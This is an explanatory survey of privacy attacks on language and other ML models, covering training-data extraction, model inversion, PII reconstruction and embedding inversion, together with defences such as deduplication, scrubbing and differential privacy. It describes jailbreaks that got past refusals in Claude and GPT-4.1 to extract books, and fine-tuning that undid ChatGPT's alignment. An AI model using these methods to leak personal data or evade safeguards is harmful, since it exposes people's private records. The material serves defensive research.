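A real attacker usually doesn't have the beginning of the passage. To see how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues looked at 5,010 passages that GPT-Neo 6B was known to complete correctly. They prompted the model with random snippets from Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. Just over a third of the 5,010 passages turned up in the output. The output also contained 618 other passages that the model had failed to complete when given their true beginnings, so each test misses some memorised text.

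The standard test also checks only one answer per passage, which the model builds by choosing the most probable token every time. Most chat products choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction*, instead ask how many tries an attacker would need. If each try produces the passage with probability p, the number of tries n for a 90% chance of at least one success is

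n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, that is −2.303 divided by −0.0010005, or about 2,300 tries. After 1,000 tries the chance is only 63%.

A 50-token passage can reach a probability of 0.001 in different ways. If the model assigns each correct token a probability of 0.87, each is the most likely choice, and the standard test counts the passage as extractable. The test does not count it if the model assigns a probability of 1 to 49 of the tokens and 0.001 to the other. An attacker who samples answers at random needs about 2,300 tries in both cases.

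### Generating and ranking text from GPT-2

The first well-known extraction of training text from a large language model dates from 2021. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with OpenAI's GPT-2 and used membership scores to rank them by how likely they were to be training text. One score compared GPT-2's loss on a passage with that of a smaller model, and another compared it with how well ordinary compression software could shrink the passage. The second comparison helps filter out repetitive text, which has a low loss but also compresses well.

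The researchers selected 1,800 candidates and checked them by hand, mainly through web searches. About 600 were training text. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a later account by members of the team, these ranged from news headlines to random identifiers and included the contact details of a researcher who had put them online.

Most of the difficulty in extracting training text from GPT-2 lay in checking whether its output was memorised. The 600 examples made the threat look small because they amounted to about 0.00001% of the training data. When Nasr and colleagues automated the check in 2023, they found about 166,000 distinct 50-token passages from the web in a billion tokens of GPT-2's output.

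### Undoing ChatGPT's alignment

Companies train chatbots to act as assistants and to refuse certain requests. This training, called alignment, seemed to prevent extraction. Nasr and colleagues prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, with random snippets. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to 50-token passages from the web, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation.

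The researchers then found an unusual request that made the chat model stop answering as an assistant and simply continue text, as it had in pretraining. Much of the output was nonsense, but some of it was training text. Queries costing $200 produced more than 10,000 distinct examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. They included personal details of dozens of people, a bitcoin address, paragraphs from novels and a website's terms of service. The team estimated that a larger budget would have yielded more than ten times as much.

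OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers checked the output against a 9-terabyte collection of text built from four public training datasets. They searched for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, which are very unlikely to be coincidences. The search misses any training text that isn't in the collection, so the count of 10,000 is a minimum.

The attack didn't work on any other production model the team tried. They reported it to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

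*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) added a second attack, which uses fine-tuning to undo the model's alignment. Cooper, who worked on the study, explains that Rando used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make ChatGPT more willing to output memorised text. The fine-tuned model then reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles that came from OpenAI's earlier training, not from the examples Rando had uploaded. Together, the two attacks recovered thousands of training examples.

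OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service, which will prevent attackers from using this method on its models. Anyone can still fine-tune an open-weight model. Both attacks show that alignment had left the training text in the weights and only made it harder to extract.

### Whole books from four production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether this was still true of commercial models in August and September 2025. They chose 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, mostly because an earlier study had found that the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them.

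The procedure has two phases. In the first, the researchers gave the model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds. They began the second phase only if the reply roughly matched the real text.

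In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue. They supplied no more of the book, so any further text had to come from the model. The process ended when the model refused, when it produced text marking the end of the book, or when the budget ran out.

The researchers then measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appeared in the output in long matching blocks and in the right order. Their software finds runs of identical words, joins runs separated by tiny differences and discards any short blocks. It then repeats this with a slightly looser rule for joining, and keeps only blocks with at least 100 matching words:

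near-verbatim recall = words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
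| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models failed the first phase on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. This suggests that good guessing alone doesn't explain the recovered text.

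The differences between the models depend partly on their safeguards. GPT-4.1 always refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4.0% is a poor guide to how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorised.

Ahmed and colleagues also adjusted the length of replies for each model, partly to avoid output filters, and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. Gemini's results varied considerably with two settings that discourage repetition. They therefore decline to rank the models by how much they memorise or how well they resist extraction.

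All four models date from the first half of 2025. The procedure still worked on some of them in December 2025, when the 90-day disclosure period ended, but these results can't show how the production models of late 2026 would respond.

### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They report that, when given summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books, even when the fine-tuning had used only novels by a different author.

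Cooper, who also worked on the research on production models, argues that this percentage is not a valid measure of memorisation. It pools matches of five or more words from 100 generated versions of each excerpt, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could easily match by chance. The summaries also supply names and events in the right order, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases without having memorised them. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, and the fragments were of little use to anyone who didn't already own the book.

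One of the study's own tests supports this criticism. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, though its longest match was only 18 words.

The current version of the study breaks down the matches by length. In the tests across different authors, 77% of the matched words came from runs of five to nine words and 5.6% from runs of more than 50. The long runs, which are much harder to dismiss, covered 69% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output, and the longest passage from any model exceeded 460 words. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction. They are good evidence that fine-tuning can make models reproduce memorised books, but the 85–90% figure probably overstates how much of the text they reproduce.

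### Examples from later training

Most extraction research concerns pretraining text. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, Barbero and colleagues (2025) studied the smaller sets of questions and answers that developers use after pretraining to teach a model to follow instructions or solve mathematical problems. They gave open models only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The models then wrote user messages, many very close to examples from this later training.

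The researchers compared texts by meaning instead of exact wording, using software that converts each text into a list of numbers. They estimated that comparing character strings would have missed at least nine-tenths of the matches, because trivial differences, such as a changed number in a sum, lower the similarity score. They also trained a base model on the extracted examples and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A competitor could therefore use extraction to copy some of the value of a costly dataset.

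Similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long exact match, since a model that has learned to write school mathematics problems will naturally produce some that resemble its training examples. The method also requires control over the start of the model's input, which a visitor to the retailer's chat window doesn't have because the retailer's software puts the system prompt first. If the retailer published its fine-tuned model, anyone could try to extract examples from its later training, which would include the retailer's support conversations.

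### Leaks in ordinary use

Users can receive training text without asking for it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared ordinary prompts with extraction attempts on three open models, the largest being OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters. They could confirm matches by searching each model's complete training data.

The longest match between a reply and the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an everyday sentence and 25 to 32 when it was the true beginning of a training document. At most 0.03% of replies to everyday sentences were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% in the extraction attempts.

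The models often reproduced as much training text with no prompt as they did under attack. Most of it was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the data. This fits the explanation that repetition leads to memorisation. A high rate of copying therefore doesn't necessarily put anyone's privacy at risk. These were base models without chat training, so the rates for a finished assistant may differ.

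### Names, addresses and contact details

Subramani and colleagues tested whether the Pythia models reproduce personal details from the Pile, the public dataset they were trained on. They checked by hand 483 email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and phone numbers in the dataset, then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before a detail to see whether it would produce the detail exactly.

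| Type of detail | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Phone numbers with +1 country code | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All | 2.7% | 13.6% |

Phone numbers may be harder to memorise because their digits follow few patterns. An email address often contains the owner's name and employer, which may already be in the preceding text, so the model may have inferred some of the addresses without having memorised them.

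Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, investigated that possibility in 32 languages. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model the 100 tokens before each detail, and it reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. For each detail, they also measured how much of it the prompt already contained:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the detail / length of the detail

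For email addresses, the overlap averaged 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Some phone numbers differed by only a digit or two from a fax number in the prompt. When the researchers counted only cases with little overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero. The model produced the right email address 0.06% of the time when given just a person's name in a short request.

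A model that completes a colleague's email address from a company's usual format reveals little that a person couldn't guess. But a high overlap doesn't prove that the model guessed, since it may have memorised the address. Subramani and colleagues didn't control for overlap, so some of their 13.6% may be guesses. The two teams also used different models and training data, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from guessing. Neither study covers postal addresses or medical details.

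Repetition can make personal details much easier to extract. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that had trained on the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an email header with every field blank. On average, the output contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron collection. Regular correspondents' addresses recur throughout such a collection, so the model had many chances to learn them. The researchers counted only addresses they could find in the training data, because a model asked to write an email will almost always produce something that looks like an address.

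The results on famous books don't apply directly to private records. Popular novels are likely to appear in training data many times, through copies, quotations and study guides. An attacker can also copy the opening words from the book and check the output against the rest. A customer's complaint may appear only once, and an outsider usually doesn't know how it begins or continues. When GPT-4.1 failed to reproduce *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a convincing scene with the right characters and a similar plot. An attacker who got an equally convincing complaint from the retailer's assistant couldn't easily tell whether the customer or the address was real.

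Fine-tuning for several passes removes part of this protection. Some details also recur within the retailer's conversations. The model is much more likely to reproduce the address of a customer who complained 40 times, or the direct phone number in an employee's email signature, than a detail that appears only once.

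## Reconstructing records the model does not recite

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker already knows part of a record, proposes values for the rest and uses the model's answers to choose between them. Unlike extraction, this doesn't depend on the model supplying the missing text.

### Running a dosing model backwards

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion, an attack that works back from a model's output to its input. The paper attacked a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. The model was a simple formula fitted to the records of 2,644 patients, and its inputs included age, height, weight and two genetic markers.

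The attacker knows a patient's actual dose and some background, such as age and weight, and wants to learn one of the markers. The attack has four steps:

1. List every complete record that fits the known facts, using each possible variant of the marker.
2. Run the model on each record.
3. Give a record more weight if its predicted dose is close to the real one and if its values are common among patients.
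4. Add up the weights for each variant and choose the variant with the highest total.

The total for a variant g is

score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d)

The sum covers the listed records x that contain variant g. The model predicts the dose f(x), the patient takes dose y, and π is the probability of y given f(x). Each p is the share of patients with that value. Medical researchers often publish these shares and the model's typical error, so the attacker doesn't need access to the patients' records.

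One marker has three variants, and always guessing the most common one was right 36% of the time. The attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate. A model trained on the original records to predict the marker directly was only about 5 points more accurate than the attack. For the second marker, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time.

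### Recovering a face from a name

A photograph has thousands of pixels, so trying every possible input is infeasible. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, found a method for face recognition that avoids this search. They trained three models on photographs of 40 people. Given a photograph, each model returned a confidence score for every name.

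The attacker starts with a blank image and a name. Software works out how changing each pixel would affect the confidence score for that name, adjusts the whole image slightly and repeats this up to 5,000 times. Paid workers who were shown the results had to pick the same person from five photographs or say that the person was absent. They were right 75% of the time for the simplest model, compared with just under 20% for random guessing. The two more complex models gave blurrier faces.

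With the model's weights, the attack took 1.4 seconds on the simplest model. With only the confidence scores, it took about a minute on that model and would have taken 50 to 80 days on either of the others. *The Secret Revealer* later presented a version that works well on deep neural networks, where earlier attempts had produced unconvincing images.

When used on a face recognition model, model inversion recovers an image that the model strongly associates with a name. Shokri and colleagues point out that this image is not an actual member of the training set. It still threatens privacy because all the training photographs under each name show the same person. If the label were "customer" and covered thousands of people, the same method would probably produce a face that matches no real person.

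### Facts about a population

The warfarin attack has a different problem. It may rely only on the general medical fact that people with a certain genetic variant tend to need less of the drug, and not on the patient's own record.

Comparing attacks on people inside and outside the training set can help separate memorized records from general knowledge. Fredrikson and colleagues made this comparison using 853 patients they had left out of training. The attack was only about 3 points more accurate for the training patients, so most of the 22-point gain came from general knowledge about warfarin. The small difference persisted, however, when they divided the patients in other ways.

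In the face-recognition paper, the same comparison gave a more worrying result for a lifestyle survey. A commercial service had published a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of questions, along with the number of respondents who had followed each path. Using those counts, the attack identified 21% of the respondents who had admitted infidelity, with no false positives. Its positive predictions were significantly less reliable for people outside the training set, so taking part in the survey had exposed the respondents.

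A second comparison tests whether the attacker needs the model at all. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a record and wants one sensitive field. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of filling gaps from similar records, with attacks on a model. In one test on Texas hospital data, each method picked the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the share who were Hispanic, depending on how many similar records the attacker already had.

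| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack using the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's weights | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Access to the model's weights doubles the share of correct picks for an attacker with 50 records, because the model provides knowledge about the population that the attacker lacked. An attacker with 5,000 records gains almost nothing from the model.

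Comparing people inside and outside the training set measures what someone risks by contributing a record, while comparing attacks with and without the model measures what everyone risks when an organisation releases it. Leaving a patient's record out would protect that patient from the first risk but hardly at all from the second.

### Ranking candidates for a missing detail

Language models allow a more direct attack on a particular record. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has a training sentence with a personal detail removed. This could happen if a court publishes redacted judgments and a company trains a model on the originals.

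The attacker inserts each candidate into the gap, computes the target model's loss on the whole sentence and chooses the candidate with the lowest loss. If the attacker has no list of candidates, the target model can generate some. A public model fills any other gaps in the sentence. The attacker needs the target model's token probabilities but not its weights.

Scoring the whole sentence lets the attacker use the words after the gap. An earlier method only asked the model to continue from the words before the gap. This earlier method works badly for emails, because the recipient's name often appears near the top, with few clues before it.

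Suppose an attacker has a redacted complaint from the retailer's training data, "please collect the kettle from 12 [street]", and knows that the customer's village has three streets. In this example, each version of the sentence is ten tokens long, and the losses below are invented.

| Candidate | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Street | 2.05 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
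| Church Road | 2.36 | 2.30 | 0.06 |
| Mill Lane | 2.60 | 2.10 | 0.50 |

The customer probably lives in Mill Lane. Fine-tuning made the Mill Lane version about 150 times as probable (e raised to the power 10 × 0.50) and the other two less than twice as probable. The High Street version has the lowest loss after fine-tuning, but High Street is a common street name and that version was already the most probable before fine-tuning.

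*R.R.* (2025) uses this kind of correction. It prompts the fine-tuned model to rewrite a redacted text with the gaps filled in, collects candidates from several attempts, and ranks them using the original model's loss as a reference. An attacker therefore needs the original model too, which is easy to get if the company fine-tuned an open one.

Lukas and colleagues used only the loss after fine-tuning, but excluded details that the original model could already supply. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on three collections of text. Some versions used differential privacy, the mathematical limit on the influence of any one training record, with ε set to 8 (a lower ε means a stricter limit). The table shows how often the attack on the 774-million-parameter version chose the right detail. The tests without a list covered only people's names.

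| Training text | List of 100 | List of 100, with differential privacy | No list | No list, with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights court cases | 70.1% | 8.3% | 18.3% | 0.55% |
| Enron emails | 50.5% | 3.8% | 12.7% | 0.55% |
| Reviews of healthcare providers | 28.3% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.35% |

Without a good list of candidates, the attack often failed because the right name never came up. Differential privacy greatly reduced the risk, but the attack still succeeded 8.3% of the time, about eight times the rate expected from random guessing. One likely reason is that differential privacy was applied to individual records, while the same name may appear in many of them.

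### An attacker who knows every other record

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has the model's weights and every training record except one. The same principle applies to averages. If a firm publishes the average salary of ten employees, anyone who knows nine of the salaries can calculate the tenth.

For simple models such as logistic regression, a formula recovers the missing record in much the same way. For neural networks, the researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the missing record from the first one's weights. The attack worked on both kinds of model.

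Nobody attacking the retailer is likely to know 49,999 of its 50,000 support conversations. The assumption is useful for testing defences, because if an attacker who knows that much can't reconstruct the remaining record, someone who knows less shouldn't be able to either. Differential privacy offers a similar guarantee, since its limit holds whatever the attacker already knows. Balle and colleagues found that differential privacy could stop their attack at settings that reduced the model's accuracy only slightly.

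### Models fine-tuned on medical and legal conversations

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested a situation closer to the retailer's. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and added follow-up requests that used personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the conversations. Because the details were invented, the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

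Their attack, COVA, needs token probabilities but not the weights or the original model. It builds up many possible answers token by token and keeps some that begin with an unlikely token, since a correct date or city may start badly and still have the highest probability overall. For cities and birth dates, it then corrects for answers that are common anyway:

score(C) = ln p(C | the facts known about the person) − ln p(C | a generic opening)

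A generic opening might be "The date of birth is". The subtraction serves the same purpose as comparing the fine-tuned model with the original in the Mill Lane example.

The table shows how often the right answer was among the attack's best 50 guesses in the medical data, before and after fine-tuning.

| Detail | Only the name known | Redacted conversation known |
|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% → 15.7% | 8.0% → 22.6% |
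| Email address | 7.9% → 15.9% | 9.0% → 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% |

Fine-tuning clearly leaked some information, but an attacker who knew only a name could already guess many of the cities. Allowing fifty guesses is also generous. With five, the same attacker found 2.5% of the cities and 4.6% of the email addresses. The threat is greater if the attacker can check guesses against another source, such as a public directory.

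Knowing the general format of the training conversations improved guesses about cities as much as having the person's redacted conversation. An attacker could easily learn this format, because anyone who uses the retailer's chat window can see its style of reply. Larger models also leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the five-guess success rate for email addresses by 4.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points in one twice as large.

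The attack also worked on a commercial model. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose interface returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. When the attacker had only a name, the success rate for guessing an email address within 50 tries rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. The retailer's chat window returns no probabilities, so an attacker there could not run COVA as designed.

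A different attack in *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) requires an attacker who can fine-tune the target further. On 757 pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, three rounds of training raised the share of addresses recovered from 27.0% to 77.7%. However, the share also reached 66.7% after training on random model-generated text. With arbitrary pairings, where nothing in one half hints at the other, the attack recovered only 2%, although the model had once memorised 95% of them. The extra training therefore seems mainly to help the model work out an address from a name, and much less to recover arbitrary facts.

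### Recovering text from a retrieval store's vectors

Embedding inversion is an attack that reconstructs text from the embeddings in a retrieval store. To search by meaning, retrieval software converts each passage into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Some organisations keep the embeddings in a separate database and assume that nobody can turn them back into text.

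Early attacks recovered only an unordered set of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced a method called Vec2Text that recovers whole sentences:

1. The attacker collects ordinary texts, gets their vectors from the same embedding model, and trains a language model to guess a text from its vector.
2. Given a stolen vector, this model writes a first guess.
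3. The attacker converts the guess into a vector and compares it with the stolen one.
4. A second trained model uses the difference to revise the guess, and the last two steps repeat.

At its best, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from clinical notes.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of health-related requests exactly, apart from capitalization and surrounding spaces, from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed. For general requests, the rates were 24.5% and 18.5%. The health texts were questions to a chatbot, often with stock phrasing, so the results may not apply to medical records. The lower rates also don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because the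 test used different texts and at most five rounds of revision.

Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a determined thief could afford. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) describe a method that works on any text embedding without special training, though they report recovering the key meaning of a text. A long passage is probably harder to recover word for word, since its vector has no more numbers than a short passage's.

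Embedding inversion recovers stored documents, not training data. A chat window doesn't return the vectors, so the attacker must first obtain them another way, such as by breaking into the database. If the retailer deletes a complaint but keeps its vector, part or all of the text may still be recoverable. Deleting the vector as well prevents this. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* advises organisations to protect embeddings as carefully as the original text.

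### Traits guessed from a user's own words

A language model can also infer personal details from what people write. If a customer mentions a delayed tram and a daughter's school exams, the model may infer the customer's likely city and age range. Furukawa and Oprea list such inference, and the use of language models to identify anonymous writers, as privacy risks separate from memorisation.

The clues in such a case are in the model's input, so retraining the model without that customer's old conversations would make no difference.

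## Protecting training data from inference attacks

The retailer can protect its 50,000 support conversations before training the model, during training, and after releasing it to the public. Measures taken before training are the most reliable, because a model can't leak a conversation it never trained on.

### Leaving data out

The retailer may not need real customers' words to get replies in its house style. Staff could write a few hundred example conversations with invented names. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) advises developers never to train on the most sensitive material, such as bank passwords and medical records.

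If the retailer uses real conversations, it can leave out the riskiest ones. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tests classifiers that estimate in advance which records a model will memorise. On three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the classifier that used every available clue reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.999. In highly repetitive datasets, counting exact and near copies of a record also worked well.

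### Removing identifiers

Scrubbing software replaces names, addresses and similar details in text with a placeholder, but it misses some. Lukas and colleagues cite a test on clinical records in which such software found 97% of names and 80% of care-unit numbers. If each of the retailer's conversations contained one name, a 97% success rate would leave 1,500 names in the training data.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tools for scrubbing personal details from text, using texts about invented people whose traits followed US census statistics. After each tool had scrubbed a text, a language model tried to infer the person's details. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or if fewer than five people in the country were likely to share the traits it recovered.

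The average risk after scrubbing was 44% when identifiers appeared in their standard form and 69% when they appeared in an unusual form, such as a spelled-out phone number. Most tools did nothing about details that the text only implied. Microsoft's Azure tool reduced the risk most but often also deleted harmless text. Tools based on language models were more precise but needed more computing power.

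Removing every name from a text may not be enough to hide who it is about. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports that a researcher identified the people behind 6 of 24 anonymised interviews by matching the research projects they described to published papers. A complaint about a kettle is less distinctive than a research project, but it may still identify the customer if it describes a house fire and a local news report.

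### Removing duplicates

Repeating a passage in the training data disproportionately increases the risk of its extraction. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models output a passage that appeared ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

They also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on a large web dataset and the other on a version of it without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first produced 1,427,212 distinct passages of training text and the second 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Earlier research had found that removing the repeats did not make models worse at predicting text.

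Deduplication made leaks rarer, but an attacker could still recognise them. The best of three membership tests, which compares the model's loss with another model's, had an AUC of 0.88 on the first model's output and 0.87 on the second's. Doubling the number of passes over the same data roughly tripled how often a model output its training text, so the retailer should stop training as soon as the replies are good enough.

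Most deduplication software looks for exact matches and misses near copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted invented passages in the training data of four models, along with altered copies. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced added about 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced added 13% to 19% as much. Memorisation in these models depended much more on shared wording than on shared meaning.

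Near copies are common. In a web dataset whose developers had already deduplicated it by document, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed by about 10%. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of colleagues who each ask a chatbot to rework a different document about the same confidential project. At the retailer, a customer might paste the same complaint into five chats and change the first line each time. Stricter software could catch these copies, but it would also remove more useful text.

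### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. Let D be a training set, and let D′ be the same set with one record added or removed. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

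Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training involves random choices, so each possible result has a probability. A small ε means that adding or removing one record barely changes these probabilities. The second parameter, δ, allows a small additional change, usually far below one in a million for large datasets.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the trained models that would lead an attacker to flag a certain record as a member. If the record was in the training data, the chance of getting such a model is the attack's true-positive rate. If the record was left out, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore

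true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table applies this at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and treats δ as negligible. The last column assumes that one candidate in 100 is a member.

| ε | Most members an attack can flag | Most flags that can be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 91% |

At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules nothing out. The definition also applies with D and D′ swapped, which lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

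### DP-SGD step by step

Developers usually train a model with differential privacy by using DP-SGD, which changes how training uses gradients. A gradient is the list of numbers showing how to adjust every weight to reduce the loss. The steps are:

1. The software chooses a limit C on the length of a gradient. From the target ε and δ, the number of records, the batch size and the planned number of steps, it calculates how much noise it will need. This noise level is σ.
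2. It draws a random batch of B records.
3. It computes a separate gradient g for each record, where ordinary training needs only one for the whole batch.
4. It clips each gradient by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, an unusual complaint with a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
5. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divides by B.
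6. It adjusts the weights and returns to step 2 until it has used the planned number of steps.

Clipping limits each complaint's contribution to the gradient sum to at most C. If 10,000 conversations all push the weights towards a polite greeting, their gradients add up and outweigh the noise. A street name that appears in a single complaint has no other gradients to reinforce it, so the noise can hide it. Larger batches help because the signal from common patterns grows with the batch and the noise does not.

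Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, so the calculation in step 1 has to cover the whole run. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that once training ends, no later computation on the result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The retailer could therefore publish the model's weights without weakening the guarantee.

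### Why a weak guarantee can still help

An ε of 8 allows almost perfect membership inference in theory, but attacks perform much worse in tests. Lukas and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on human rights court cases. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Measure | No defence | Scrubbing | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
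| Right detail chosen from 100 | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

The guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset and for an attacker who knows all the other records. The usual calculation for DP-SGD also assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update, whereas a real attacker sees only the finished model or its answers. Clipping and noise still reduce each record's influence on the model, which may be enough to defeat the attacks people actually use. In this experiment, the undefended model sometimes leaked details that appeared only once in the training data, but the DP-SGD version never did.

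These results apply to particular attacks on an old model. A small ε would guarantee a limit on how much any future attack could reveal about the training data, but with ε = 8 the retailer would be relying on nobody finding a much better attack.

Scrubbing stopped extraction but left most of each text in place, so membership inference still worked. The leak counts of zero may also somewhat understate leakage, because the researchers used automatic tagging both to remove details and to count leaks, and a detail that the tagger missed could escape both steps. The increase in perplexity is partly unavoidable, since the undefended model's perplexity also rose to 14 when software masked the personal details in its output.

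### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, in September 2025. It was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences per batch.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document may fill several sequences, and the developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Because each copy counts separately, seven copies of a one-sequence document raise ε from 2 to 14 by the simplest calculation, which gives no useful limit. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, say that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally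 supply one that appears in many.

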